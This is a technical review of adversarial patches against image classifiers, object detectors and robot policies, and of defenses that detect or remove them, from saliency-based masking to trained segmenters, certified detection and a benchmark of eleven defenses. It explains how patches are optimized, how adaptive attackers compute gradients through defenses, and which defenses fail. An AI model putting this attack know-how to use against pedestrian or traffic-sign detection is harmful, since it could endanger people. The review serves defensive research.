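# Detecting adversarial patches: from saliency methods to certified detection

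## What an adversarial patch is and what detecting one means

An adversarial patch is a small region of an image whose content an attacker has chosen to make a computer vision model commit an error. In practice, it is often a printed sticker or a sheet of cardboard. The attacker leaves the rest of the image unchanged. Patches work against both classifiers, which assign one label to a whole picture, and object detectors, which draw boxes around the things in a scene and label each box. Most patches are clearly visible, but a passer-by will probably mistake one for street art, and in many systems no person looks at the images.

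An adversarial patch is one kind of adversarial example, an input that someone has deliberately altered to make a neural network err. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) lists dozens of attacks that work through the physical world, including patches, stickers, patterned clothing and projected light. Patches are distinctive because the attacker controls only one bounded area.

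### How an attacker makes a patch

In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) wanted to make a single sticker that would work in any scene, even if the attacker didn't know beforehand what else would be in the picture. Their method needs a copy of the model, or copies of a few similar ones. The attacker pastes a starting pattern onto a photograph and runs the model to get the probability of the label they want, such as "toaster". Because a neural network is a differentiable function, a computer can calculate which small change in the colour of each patch pixel would raise that probability. Together, these directions form the gradient. The attacker shifts each pixel a little along it, pastes the new version onto other photographs, and repeats the process. The model's parameters stay fixed throughout.

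Each time, the patch lands at a random position, with a random rotation and scale. In symbols, the attacker looks for the patch p that maximizes

E [ log Pr(target label | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

where A pastes p onto the photograph x at location l after a transformation t, and E is the average over photographs, locations and transformations.

The averaging lets a patch keep working after it is printed. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) had introduced it earlier that year in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* as "expectation over transformation", because attacks fitted to a single view tended to fail once the camera moved or the light changed. Yuan and Zhang (2026) found the same problem in *AdvScene*, where they placed patches in 3D reconstructions of real scenes and moved a virtual camera around them. Without the averaging, the patches had almost no effect across changes of distance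 and angle. Most of the benefit came from averaging over rotation, scaling and perspective, while averaging over blur or camera noise alone barely helped.

Brown's group photographed a table with a banana on it. VGG16, a standard classifier of the time, labeled the photo "banana" with 97% confidence. When the group put the printed sticker on the table, VGG16 labeled the photo "toaster" with 99% confidence. A universal patch like this must be much larger than one made for a single known image. The sticker had some effect on a phone app whose model the group had not trained against, but only when it filled a significant part of the frame.

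Brown and colleagues also suggested why the patch works. A classifier must give one label to a scene that may contain several objects, so it learns to pick out the most salient one, and the patch is more salient to the network than any real object. If they are right, the patch should also leave a conspicuous trace that a defender can find, as the designers of the earliest detectors hoped.

Two years later Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, used the same kind of optimization to make a person disappear from an object detector. The person holds a square of about 40 cm in front of the body. The optimization drives down a sum of three terms:

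L = α·L_nps + β·L_tv + L_obj

L_obj is the highest score that the detector, YOLOv2, gives to the presence of any object. L_nps measures how far the patch's colours are from those a printer can produce, L_tv penalizes abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, and α and β are weights. The group tested the patches digitally on photographs of pedestrians. At a threshold where the detector found everyone in the clean photographs, it found 87% of people with a patch of random noise, but only 26% with the best optimized patch. The noise control matters because any patch hides part of the body. The group filmed a demonstration of the printed patch but did not measure its effect. It seemed to work quite well if the person held it in the right place.

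These were models of the 2010s, but patches remain a threat. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports hiding pedestrians with printed 24 cm squares. In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) attacked robot policies, which are models that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. In simulation, they laid a 25 cm patch under the object the robot had to handle. The policy they had optimized against completed 95.5% of its tasks with no patch, 62% with a random one and 32.5% with the most effective one. The drop with a random patch shows that this policy was already fragile. The effect of optimizing the patch is clearer in a second policy, whose parameters the attack never used. Its completion rate fell from 99% with no patch to 92% with a random patch and 42% with an optimized one.

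How well these attacks work on real roads is less clear. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried published sign-hiding attacks on four commercial car models. Of 30 combinations of sign, attack, training model and car, 28 had no effect and two worked every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. Even with full access to the model, Yuan and Zhang got their printed patches to succeed in only 45% of photographs, and in 20 to 25% from beyond three metres. Patches are therefore unreliable, but defenders can't ignore them, because an attacker can try several and keep one that works.

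### The threat model

A threat model states what the attacker knows and may change. For patches the second part fits on one line:

x' = (1 − P)·x + P·z

Here x is the clean image and x' is the image the model receives. P is a grid of the same size with a 1 at every pixel inside the patch and a 0 everywhere else, and the dot stands for pixel-by-pixel multiplication. So x' equals x outside the patch and an arbitrary image z inside it. P must come from a fixed set of allowed regions, and A(x) is the set of every x' the attacker can produce from x. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) defines the attack this way, and *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) does the same with the zeros and ones swapped.

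In the usual setting, P is one square that can be anywhere in the image, up to a maximum size that the defender estimates conservatively, commonly 2% of the pixels. The attacker knows the model and the defense completely. Assuming a square is less restrictive than it may seem, because an attacker who controls a square also controls every shape that fits inside it, as Chiang, Ni and colleagues point out in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (2020). This setting does not cover a larger patch or a second one.

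Much of the research on adversarial examples uses a different threat model, in which the attacker can change every pixel of the image, but only by an amount too small for a person to notice. An attacker using a patch can change only a small fraction of the pixels, but can set them to any value.

Being able to place a patch anywhere in the image makes an attack much stronger. Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025) measured this effect in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*. Their benchmark, PatchMap, slides ten ready-made patches in steps of two pixels across photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, and records the output of ResNet-50, a widely used classifier, at each position. One of the patches, optimized for the label "plate", covers 5% of the image at full size. At the best of four preset positions near the centre, it caused an error on 32% of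 the images that the classifier otherwise got right. Random placement raised that to 39%, and placement over the main object, located by a separate segmentation model, raised it to 46%. For 84% of the images, at least one position caused an error. Even when the patch was only 10 by 10 pixels, or 0.2% of the image, there was such a position for 69% of them.

Part of this is presumably ordinary occlusion, since with thousands of tries per image, a few will cover the one feature that the classifier depends on. The coverage is also less complete than "exhaustive" suggests, because the 110 million model runs that Kimhi and colleagues report amount to well under 1% of the 19 billion possible combinations of image, patch, size and position. Neither point helps a defender much, because an attacker who can search for the weak spot of a particular image has far better odds than the average placement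 suggests. A defense that guards only the centre, or that its designers tested only at random positions, remains untested against such an attacker.

### What a defense can return

People use "detecting a patch" to mean several different things. At minimum, a detector outputs an alert, a yes or no for the whole image. The rest of the system may then discard the image or, as *CrossCert* (2024) describes, pass it to a fallback procedure. Without a fallback, attackers can exploit the alerts themselves. Xiang and colleagues note that an attacker can keep triggering alerts to stop the system from making any prediction, which is a serious problem in a car without a human driver.

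A defense may also mark the pixels it attributes to the patch. This is more useful than an alert alone because a person or another program can inspect the marked area. It is also harder to get right, because a defense can have good evidence that an image contains a patch without being able to locate it. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) treats patch detection and segmentation as a separate category of defense for object detectors.

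Once a defense has located a suspected patch, it can repair the image before the model processes it. It either blanks out the suspicious pixels or fills them in to match their surroundings (inpainting). *IPG* (2025) credits an early version of this approach to Hayes, who took the idea from methods for removing digital watermarks. If the repair misses the patch or erases a real object, the model still returns an answer, and nobody is warned of the mistake.

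The most ambitious output is a corrected label, the one the image would have received without the patch. Sometimes no method can supply it. *PatchCensor* (2021) gives the example of a patch that hides the critical part of the object, so the information needed to label it is missing. An alert may still be possible in that case, which is a good reason to study detection in its own right rather than as an incomplete form of recovery.

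### Tests and proofs

Any of these outputs can be supported by experiments or by a proof. An empirical defense is supported only by tests against particular attacks, so it may fail against a new attack designed to defeat it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that is designed after the defense is complete, exploits full knowledge of it, and is restricted only by the threat model. For a patch, the attacker typically includes the defense in the optimization loop. The gradient is then computed through both the detector and the model, and each step moves the pixels towards a pattern that causes the error without being detected.

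*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls resistance to attacks that ignore the defense "necessary but not sufficient". Adaptive attacks by the designers themselves don't settle the matter either. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues circumvented all thirteen defenses they selected from leading machine learning conferences, even though each had come with an attempt at adaptive evaluation. They studied defenses against adversarial examples in general, not patch detectors specifically, but a patch detector supported only by tests has the same problem, because a failed attack may mean either that the defense is sound or that the attack is weak.

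A certified defense replaces the tests with a proof that covers every attack inside the threat model, including attacks that nobody has thought of yet. The proof always concerns a given clean image x with true label y. It comes in two strengths:

- Certified detection: for every x' in A(x), either the model still returns y or the defense raises an alert.
- Certified recovery: for every x' in A(x), the defended system returns y.

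Detection is a weaker requirement, and *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) describes the purpose of detection as higher coverage of clean images.

Checking the condition requires the true label, so researchers run the check on labelled test images and report the share that pass, called the certified accuracy. This is an estimate of how the system will perform in deployment. Xiang and colleagues say they do not aim to guarantee the result for an individual image in deployment. A system can trivially achieve certified detection by raising an alert on every image, so a guarantee means little without the false alarm rate and the clean accuracy, which is the share of unattacked test images that the system labels correctly.

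A proof is conceivable because the attacker has far more choice over what a patch contains than over where it sits. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels holds 7,500 colour values with 256 levels each, so the number of possible patches has about 18,000 digits, which is too many for any defender to check. But in an image of 224 by 224 pixels, that patch can sit in only 30,625 places. A computer can check all of them, and it has far fewer to check if it covers the image with masks somewhat larger than the patch. The attacker also can't change any pixel outside the patch, so the rest of the image is exactly what the camera would have recorded anyway. The question is whether these restrictions are enough to make detection tractable.

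## Detectors based on saliency, image statistics and heuristic masking

The first patch detectors searched the image for a property that their designers thought a patch needed in order to work, rather than checking every position where a patch could be. For example, if Brown's group is right that patches work by being salient, a saliency map should show where the patch is. Most of these methods also repair the image after finding a suspected patch, so their designers often report how many images are classified correctly after the repair rather than how many patches the method found.

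### Masking whatever stands out

*On Visible Adversarial Perturbations & Digital Watermarking* (Hayes, 2018) starts from a saliency map, which shows how strongly each pixel influences the predicted label. The map is computed much like an attacker's gradient for a patch, but over the whole image. In an ordinary photograph the influential pixels are fairly scattered, but a patch produces a dense clump of them. The defense, usually called Digital Watermarking, selects the pixels above a saliency threshold, closes small gaps between them, discards clumps below a minimum area and blacks out the remaining clumps.

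Hayes tested the defense on 400 ImageNet photographs with VGG-19. Against patches that covered 2% of the image and pushed the model to 90% confidence in a chosen label, it undid 98% of the successful attacks. Against an attacker who stopped as soon as the label changed to anything else, it undid only 63%. Attacks that stop this early leave a weaker trace, so the method works best against attacks that are stronger than they need to be.

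The defense also damages clean images, where the most salient region is usually the object itself. In Hayes's test, the clean accuracy of VGG-19 fell from 74.2% to 65.4%. Naseer, Khan and Porikli (2018), in *Local Gradients Smoothing*, ran the same defense on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with Inception v3, and clean accuracy fell from 75.6% to 52.8%. Accuracy was higher (67.7%) on images with a small patch near the border than on clean images, presumably because the patch drew the mask away from the object.

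Naseer's group based their own defense on the pixels and ignored the network. Their premise is that a patch contains abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. The method measures the size of the change at each pixel and rescales it to lie between 0 and 1, which gives a map g(x). It then divides the map into overlapping blocks of 15 by 15 pixels, sets g to zero in every block whose average is 0.1 or less, and darkens what is left:

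x̂ = x · (1 − λ·g(x))

λ sets how strongly the method darkens pixels, and λ·g(x) is capped at 1. With λ = 2.3, the strongest setting, a pixel with g = 0.2 in a suspicious block keeps 54% of its brightness, and a pixel with g above about 0.43 turns black. Under attack with a 2% patch, this setting raised the accuracy of Inception v3 from 11.0% to 70.9%, while clean accuracy fell only from 75.6% to 71.1%.

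Jedi, which Tarchoun and colleagues published in 2023, uses entropy instead. Entropy measures how unpredictable the pixel values in a small window are, so it is low for a clear sky and high for random noise. *SpaNN* (2025) describes a version of Jedi that raises alerts. This version computes an entropy map of the image and keeps the areas above a threshold derived from clean images. An autoencoder, a neural network that here completes the outline of the patch, turns these areas into a mask, and the program inpaints the masked area. It then runs the classifier on both the original and the repaired image, and raises an alert if the labels differ. Dense foliage should therefore cause a false alert only if the label depended on it.

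### Pasting the suspicious region into other images

In a clean photograph of a dog, the salient region is usually the dog, so saliency alone can't distinguish an attack from an ordinary object. Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino (2018), in *SentiNet*, added a second test, which pastes the salient region into other photographs and checks whether the classifier then gives them the original image's label. If the region is an adversarial patch that causes the label "toaster", the classifier should label most of these photographs "toaster", but if it is only a dog's ear, the classifier should not label them "dog".

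SentiNet uses Grad-CAM to find the region that most influences the suspicious label. Grad-CAM computes a coarse heat map of influence from one of the network's last layers, and SentiNet keeps the areas where the map exceeds 15% of its peak. To remove real objects from the region, it also makes versions of it by subtracting the heat maps of two other labels that the network assigns to parts of the image. It then pastes each region into 100 clean images and counts how many the network gives the suspicious label.

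A large region can change labels just by covering things up, so SentiNet also pastes in the same shape filled with random noise and records the model's average confidence. A patch should score high on both measures, because it changes many labels but leaves the model confident when noise replaces its content. The detector fits a curve around the pairs of scores from clean images and raises an alert for anything well outside it, so it needs no examples of attacks.

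With Brown's toaster patch, SentiNet detected 333 of 338 successful attacks, with false alerts on 4.8% of clean images. In a video of a banana next to a printed patch, it detected the patch in 93.7% of frames and raised false alerts on 9.8% of the frames without one. But the digital patches covered about a quarter of the image, which makes them easy to find. When Chen, Dash and Pattabiraman (*Jujutsu*, 2023) ran SentiNet on patches covering 5 to 7% of the image, it detected only 73% of them. They attribute this to the subtraction step, which removes the region where the heat maps overlap and any patch that lies there.

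The detector Jujutsu averages the saliency map over several noisy copies of the image and blurs it, so that a single bright pixel can't determine the result. It draws a box around the peak and pastes the contents into two other images, in the least salient part of each, where they are unlikely to hide the main object. If the classifier gives both images the original image's label, Jujutsu treats the region as a patch. It then inpaints the box in the original image and withdraws the alert if the label doesn't change. Across four datasets, Jujutsu detected about 96% of attacks, with false alerts on 0.7% of clean images. Without the inpainting check, the false alert rate averaged 3.3%.

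Both detectors assume that a patch still works when moved to another image. Chen and colleagues state this assumption and limit their threat model to universal patches with a chosen target label. They tried to extend Jujutsu to attackers who accept any wrong label, but had very limited success.

### Computing gradients through the defense

Hayes and Naseer's group both considered attackers who know the defense. Hayes reasoned that an attacker confined to a small region would get stuck, because once the patch is dense enough to trigger the mask, the mask removes it from the classifier's input and the attacker has nothing left to optimize. Hayes did find a bypass, which was to scatter the altered pixels. The defense undid 29.9% of attacks when the attacker spread 2% of the pixels over a quarter of the image, and 4.6% when they could be anywhere. An attacker with one small patch can't scatter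 pixels this way, so the defense seemed to depend on that restriction.

Masks and thresholds switch on and off abruptly, so they give the attacker no useful gradient. The backward-pass approximation, from *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, gets around this. On the forward pass, the attacker runs the real defense and model. On the backward pass, which computes the gradient, the attacker replaces the mask or threshold with a simple function that behaves similarly, usually the identity, which returns its input unchanged. The resulting gradient is only approximate, but it is often good enough to improve the patch. Naseer and colleagues tried this attack against their own defense and reported that it succeeded on 18% of images, compared with 88% on the undefended model.

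Two years later, Chiang and colleagues broke both defenses. Against Digital Watermarking they used the identity on the backward pass. Against Local Gradients Smoothing they didn't need to, because the formula x·(1 − λ·g(x)) is ordinary arithmetic and has a gradient of its own. The steps that select the blocks do not, but the formula alone told the attacker enough. The group used the same classifiers as the original papers and first checked that they could mostly reproduce the original results. They also allowed patches only in the corners of the image, which makes the attacker weaker. Accuracy on ImageNet under attack was as follows:

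| Patch size in pixels | Smoothing, attacker ignores it | Smoothing, attacker includes it | Watermarking, attacker ignores it | Watermarking, attacker includes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 × 42 | 78% | 14% | 56% | 13% |
| 52 × 52 | 75% | 5% | 49% | 8% |
| 60 × 60 | 71% | 3% | 45% | 5% |

Naseer's group probably missed this because the identity function is a poor approximation of their defense. It assumes that smoothing barely changes the image, which is false in the blocks that matter. An attacker who differentiates the formula also learns how g(x) depends on neighbouring pixels, and so how to reduce the contrast until the patch survives. Attackers had produced patches with sharp edges because they had no reason to avoid them.

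Digital Watermarking fails because its premise, Hayes's claim that a confined attacker gets stuck, is false. The mask removes the attacker's exact gradient, but an approximate one is enough for the attack to succeed. After these results, Chiang and colleagues turned to defenses that come with a proof. However, the 2025 survey by Chattopadhyay and colleagues still describes Local Gradients Smoothing as the most resistant to the backward-pass approximation among defenses of its kind.

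### Patches that don't stand out

Chiang's attack requires the attacker to know the defense. *IAP* (Dutta and Zhang, 2025) got past several of these detectors with patches optimized only against the undefended model. The patches were designed to be inconspicuous to people, and they also turned out to be hard for the detectors to find.

The attack makes a separate patch for each image. It first looks for a position where the classifier is sensitive but the texture is busy enough to hide changes. It then alters the original pixels there step by step towards the target label, with a penalty for visible differences. Each step changes the three colour channels of a pixel by the same amount, which preserves its basic colour. Changes are smaller where the eye is more sensitive. In a test, 28 people with machine learning backgrounds correctly picked out the altered image in 4.2% of pairs, against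 94.5% for a simpler attack that limits the change per pixel.

Across four classifiers, the peak of the Grad-CAM heat map lay outside the patch in about 70% of the altered images, which contradicts the premise of every saliency detector. Dutta and Zhang then made patches against ResNet-50 with the target "toaster" and tested them against six defenses. The classifier still labeled the image a toaster in 78.6% of cases after Jedi, 89.8% after Digital Watermarking and 99.8% after Jujutsu. The other three defenses, which use trained networks, outperformed Jujutsu by at most about a percentage point. Brown's original patch succeeded in 46.8% of cases against Jedi, 1.4% against Digital Watermarking and none against Jujutsu.

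Poor localization can't fully explain Jujutsu's failure. On ResNet-50, the classifier in this test, the saliency peak missed the patch in only 53.7% of images, so Jujutsu should have boxed the patch correctly in many of the others, even though it computes saliency differently. The patches probably stopped working when Jujutsu pasted them into another picture. The comparison attacks support this explanation. LaVAN, which can set the pixels of its patch to any value, succeeded against Jujutsu in 0.3% of cases, while an attack that could change each colour value by at most 16 steps out of 255 succeeded in 95.1%. A faint patch seems to depend on the image around it, so the premise that the label follows the patch also fails.

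The threat from this attack is limited. The patches covered 14% of the image, seven times the usual 2%. On another classifier, which had no defense, shrinking the patch from 14% to 2% of the image cut the success rate from 99.4% to 72.2%. The attacker also needs to know the exact image, which is realistic for someone uploading a file but not for someone putting a sticker on a road sign. Dutta and Zhang did print an adapted version that caused some wrong label in 70% of photographs, but they tested only five photographs of each of five kinds of object.

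### Can an attacker suppress the trace?

Defenders argue that a patch needs some of the properties they detect, so an adaptive attacker who suppresses those properties also weakens the patch. Chou and colleagues found that as they reduced a patch's footprint in the heat map, it fooled the classifier less often. Chen and colleagues added a penalty on saliency inside the patch to the attacker's objective, and the attack's success rate fell from 99% to 4.9% on average. The two parts of this objective conflict because one raises the patch's influence on the label and the other lowers it.

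The second result is weaker evidence than it looks. The saliency penalty is so slow to compute that Chen and colleagues estimated their original settings would have needed 540 days for one patch. They cut the number of noisy copies in each saliency map from 50 to 5 and trained on 200 images, a tenth of the number for their ordinary patches, but one patch still took 18 days. The attack may have failed because suppression is impossible, or because the optimization was too small. The reply may still be right for universal patches. The faint patches of Dutta and Zhang avoid the conflict because each has to work in only one image.

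*Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition* (Zhang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more thorough test. Its defense uses a wavelet transform, which separates fine detail from coarse. At the first level, the program computes the overall brightness of each 2-by-2 block of pixels and the horizontal, vertical and diagonal differences within it. The next level repeats this on the brightness values to pick up coarser patterns. The program blurs the image wherever the differences at any level exceed a threshold, then passes it to the object detector. This resembles Local Gradients Smoothing at several scales, and it similarly assumes that a patch needs strong contrast.

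Zhang's group attacked the defense in three ways. They computed gradients through the blurring, added a penalty on the wavelet differences, and restricted the patch to muted colours, with every value between 0.415 and 0.585 on a scale from 0 to 1. That range is as wide as the detection threshold. They measured average precision, a score out of 100 that combines how many people the detector finds with how many of its boxes are right. With no patch, the defended detector scored 96.3. The first two attacks brought it down to about 72 and the muted patch to 58.8. The muted patches hid people despite having less wavelet contrast than ordinary pieces of photographs, so a patch doesn't need strong contrast to work against a normally trained detector.

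In response, the group combined the blurring with adversarial training, in which a model learns from attacked images. They used an existing detector trained on changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. The combination scored at least 88.0 against each of the same three attacks. They also give a mathematical argument for why the two parts should complement each other, but it is flawed, so only the experiments support the combination. They prove that a change of at most ε per pixel produces wavelet differences of at most 2^i·ε at level i. From this they conclude the converse, that a patch with small wavelet differences must be a small change of the kind that adversarial training covers. The converse is false because the wavelet differences inside a flat grey square are zero, yet the square may differ from the pixels it replaces by half the brightness scale.

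Those experiments included adaptive attacks on older defenses, among them APE, which clips unusually large values inside the network on the premise that patches over-activate it. The table gives average precision for a cardboard patch like that of Thys and colleagues and for a larger patch on a T-shirt:

| Defense | Cardboard patch, normal detector | T-shirt patch, normal detector | Cardboard patch, adversarially trained | T-shirt patch, adversarially trained |
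|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.0 | 8.9 | 55.5 | 9.6 |
| Local Gradients Smoothing | 24.8 | 3.5 | 63.3 | 35.4 |
| APE | 48.0 | 25.4 | 58.3 | 42.0 |
| Jedi | 64.4 | 27.4 | 72.0 | 30.2 |
| Wavelet blurring | 58.8 | 60.2 | 88.0 | 62.0 |

On the normal detector, Local Gradients Smoothing did worse than no defense. Clipping over-active features helped a little, which suggests that an attacker can find patches without extreme activations, or that clipping removes too little of their effect. Jedi did best against the cardboard patch, which is the most favourable evidence here for the claim that high entropy is hard to suppress. But Zhang and colleagues attacked Jedi by treating it as the identity on the backward pass, the same shortcut that made Local Gradients Smoothing look strong in its designers' own test. A better approximation might well lower Jedi's figure.

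Adversarial training makes patches easier to find, because a model that has learned to ignore faint patterns forces the attacker to use strong ones. When Zhang's group optimized patches against the adversarially trained detector, the patches had more contrast than ordinary image content at all six wavelet levels the group measured. Whether a patch can hide its trace thus depends partly on the model under attack, which the defender can influence. This is still only a partial defense, since the larger T-shirt patch cut the combined system's score from 96.1 to 62.0, and a stronger attack could cut it further.

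## Models trained to find and remove patches

The patch detectors in the previous section look for a property that a person chose, such as contrast or entropy. Researchers have also trained neural networks to recognize patches from examples, or to model ordinary images well enough that a patch stands out. Most of this work protects object detectors, especially pedestrian detectors.

### Segment and Complete

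In *Segment and Complete* (SAC), Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021) trained a segmenter, a network that gives each pixel a probability of belonging to a patch. SAC marks every pixel above 50%, extends the marked area to a full square, blacks out the square and runs an unmodified object detector on what remains. Removing the whole patch matters because object detectors use context, so a patch in one corner can affect bounding boxes far from it.

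The training has two stages. In the first, the group attacked the object detector Faster R-CNN to produce 55,000 images with patches of 100 by 100 pixels, and trained the segmenter on most of them to reproduce the known outline of each patch. This teaches the segmenter what ordinary patches look like, but an attacker who knows about it can look for a patch that it misses. The second stage, self-adversarial training, therefore attacks the segmenter itself. For an image x and a position l, the program searches for the patch that makes the segmenter's output as wrong as possible:

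P̂ = argmax over P of L( S(A(x, l, P)), M )

S is the segmenter, A pastes patch P at position l, M is the true outline of the patch, and L is a loss that grows as the predicted outline departs from the true one. The program then adjusts the segmenter's parameters to reduce

λ·L( S(x), empty mask ) + (1 − λ)·L( S(A(x, l, P̂)), M )

with λ = 0.3. The first term discourages marks on clean images, and the second teaches the segmenter to find the patch that has just fooled it. Nobody has to label anything, because the program that pastes the patch knows where it is. The object detector plays no part in this stage, so the group could reuse the same segmenter with a second detector, SSD, without retraining it.

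An adaptive attacker may still get the segmenter to miss part of a patch. Shape completion uses the assumption that the patch is a square to fill in the rest. For every possible square Q with sides of s pixels, the program counts the pixels at which Q and the marked area M̂ disagree. It blacks out all of Q if

d(M̂, Q) / s² ≤ γ

Suppose the segmenter marks 7,000 of the 10,000 pixels in a patch and 500 pixels outside it. The disagreement is 3,500 pixels, or 0.35 of the patch area, so any γ of at least 0.35 guarantees that the program covers the entire patch. Since a high γ also blacks out many squares that are not the patch, the program starts at γ = 0.1, then tries 0.37 and higher values, and stops as soon as a square qualifies.

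The guarantee holds for a fixed γ, and this search weakens it. If an attacker can make the segmenter mark only a neat 50 by 50 square in the corner of a 100 by 100 patch, the search stops at the first step and leaves roughly three quarters of the patch visible. The guarantee also assumes that the segmenter is approximately right, which an adaptive attacker tries to prevent. SAC is therefore an empirical defense, even though one of its steps has a proof.

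Liu and colleagues tested SAC more thoroughly than most defenses have been tested. On COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, the undefended detector's average precision across object classes was 49.0 on clean images and 14.4 with a 100 by 100 patch. SAC left the clean score unchanged and raised the patched score to 45.0 when the attacker ignored the defense and 44.0 when the attacker computed gradients through it. Local Gradients Smoothing scored 35.2 and 15.9 under the same two attacks. Liu and colleagues also tried two more elaborate attacks on SAC's completion step, but neither worked better than the simple one.

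Most of SAC's resistance comes from self-adversarial training. Under the adaptive attack, a segmenter with only the first stage of training raised the score from 14.4 to 18.7. Self-adversarial training raised it to 40.5, and shape completion added the last 3.5 points.

Self-adversarial training could in principle cover patches with any content, because the search may set the pixels to any value, but its gradient steps presumably keep producing noise-like patterns and never natural-looking images. Jing, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PAD*, measured how often SAC's mask covered at least half of a patch. It always did for noise patches. For six patches that an image generator had made to look natural, it did for 29.7% of the copies of one patch and at most 1.3% of the copies of each of the other five.

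### Other ways to find a patch

Ad-YOLO, which Ji and colleagues published in 2021, adds "patch" to the list of classes that the object detector YOLOv2 can recognize. A single run then returns boxes for both people and patches, with almost no extra computation. Its weakness is that the two classes compete, so Ad-YOLO tends to label a patch as a person if an attacker designs it to look like one to the detector.

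In *NAPGuard*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a separate object detector whose only class is "patch", mainly to find natural-looking patches. They assume that the harmful part of a patch lies in its fine detail, and that this detail blends into the surroundings when the patch looks natural. During training, they also run a copy of each image, sharpened throughout, through the network and penalize differences between the network's internal features for the two versions. During detection, the program first blurs regions with strong coarse structure to make fine detail elsewhere easier to pick out.

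PAD needs no examples of patches. Jing and colleagues reason that a patch comes from a different source than the rest of the picture, and they look for two consequences. The first is that the patch should have little to do with its surroundings. PAD measures the mutual information between neighbouring windows A and B,

I(A; B) = H(A) − H(A | B)

which is the amount by which knowing the pixel values in B reduces the uncertainty H about those in A. The second is that a patch may have a different compression history. PAD saves the image again as a JPEG at several quality settings and records how much each pixel changes, since regions of different origin change by different amounts.

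PAD averages the two maps, keeps the highest fifth of the values and removes isolated specks. It then compares the result with outlines from Segment Anything, a general-purpose segmentation model, and blacks out any outlined region if the map covers more than half of it. Because PAD keeps the highest fifth in every image, patched or not, it relies on clean images producing only scattered specks.

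Two other defenses use generative models, which learn what ordinary images look like. In *I Don't Know You, But I Can Catch You*, Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2024) built NutNet around an autoencoder that compresses small blocks of an image and rebuilds them. They trained it to rebuild only clean content, so NutNet treats blocks that are rebuilt badly as part of a patch and paints them grey. According to the abstract, NutNet adds only 8% to the running time.

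*DIFFender* (2023) describes a defense that uses a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. The defense uses the model first to locate the patch and then to regenerate only that area, with a separately tuned text prompt for each task. *Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model* (2024), an extended version of the same work, shows why adding noise to the whole image and then removing it doesn't work at any single noise level. A little noise leaves the patch intact, while a lot destroys the structure of the scene.

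*Fight Fire with Fire* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2023) adds defensive patches to an image to detect adversarial ones. An attack that hides a person usually leaves a weak trace in the detector's output, such as a box with a "person" score of 0.2 where the detector requires 0.5. The defense places a small picture of a zebra, the "canary", at or near each such box and runs the detector again. Feng's group optimized the canary so that the detector finds it in clean images but misses it next to an adversarial patch, so a missing zebra triggers an alert. A second kind of defensive patch, the "woodpecker", counteracts the attack, and a person who appears only after it is added also triggers an alert.

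The defense picks the canary's object and position at random, so an attacker can't prepare for one particular canary. Feng and colleagues tested attackers who knew the whole scheme and had all the canaries, and report that none could bypass it completely on 688 examples, which leaves room for partial success. There are only a handful of objects and five positions, so an attacker can average over the canaries as Brown's group averaged over patch positions. The defense also treats an image without weak boxes as clean, so an attacker can avoid the canaries by pushing every score below the cutoff of 0.05. Feng and colleagues argue that patches can't hide a person this thoroughly, but their evidence comes from existing patches.

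### A benchmark of eleven defenses

The results are hard to compare because each group chose its own attacks and data. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues tested 11 defenses under common conditions. They made 94 patches using 13 attack methods and 11 object detectors, then pasted each patch into 1,000 photographs, for 94,000 images in total. Most of the patches are meant to hide people from detectors, and every person in the picture wears one.

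The table shows the nine empirical defenses' average precision for people, averaged over the 11 detectors. The last column is the worst result for any pairing of attack and detector in this comparison. Zmask masks pixels that cause unusually strong activations inside the network.

| Defense | No patch | Patched, mean | Patched, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.7 | 30.7 | |
| NutNet | 89.4 | 76.5 | 55.8 |
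| PAD | 91.4 | 76.1 | 41.0 |
| NAPGuard | 92.7 | 75.9 | 46.9 |
| Local Gradients Smoothing | 86.6 | 71.6 | 29.6 |
| Ad-YOLO | 92.7 | 63.1 | 26.6 |
| SAC | 92.7 | 60.9 | 20.6 |
| Jedi | 87.9 | 58.9 | 19.0 |
| Zmask | 91.0 | 56.7 | 6.4 |
| DIFFender | 86.6 | 56.2 | 12.0 |

The three best defenses recover about three quarters of what the patches destroy. Zheng's group replaced the smoothing step of Local Gradients Smoothing with the same filling as the other defenses, so its score does not describe the original method. The group also had to rebuild DIFFender from incomplete code, so that score may not match the original either. PAD takes about 30 seconds per image, which is too slow for a moving car. When the group photographed printed patches, several other defenses did better than PAD, which tended to mistake people for patches because a person standing in front of a wall, like a patch, has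 little in common with the surroundings.

NAPGuard's masks matched the true outlines of the patches far better than those of any other defense, but NutNet, whose masks were only average, let the fewest attacks succeed. PAD often blacks out large areas of background along with the patch, which makes its mask inaccurate but often does little harm to the detector. The best choice of defense therefore depends on whether the goal is to locate the patch or only to detect the pedestrian despite it.

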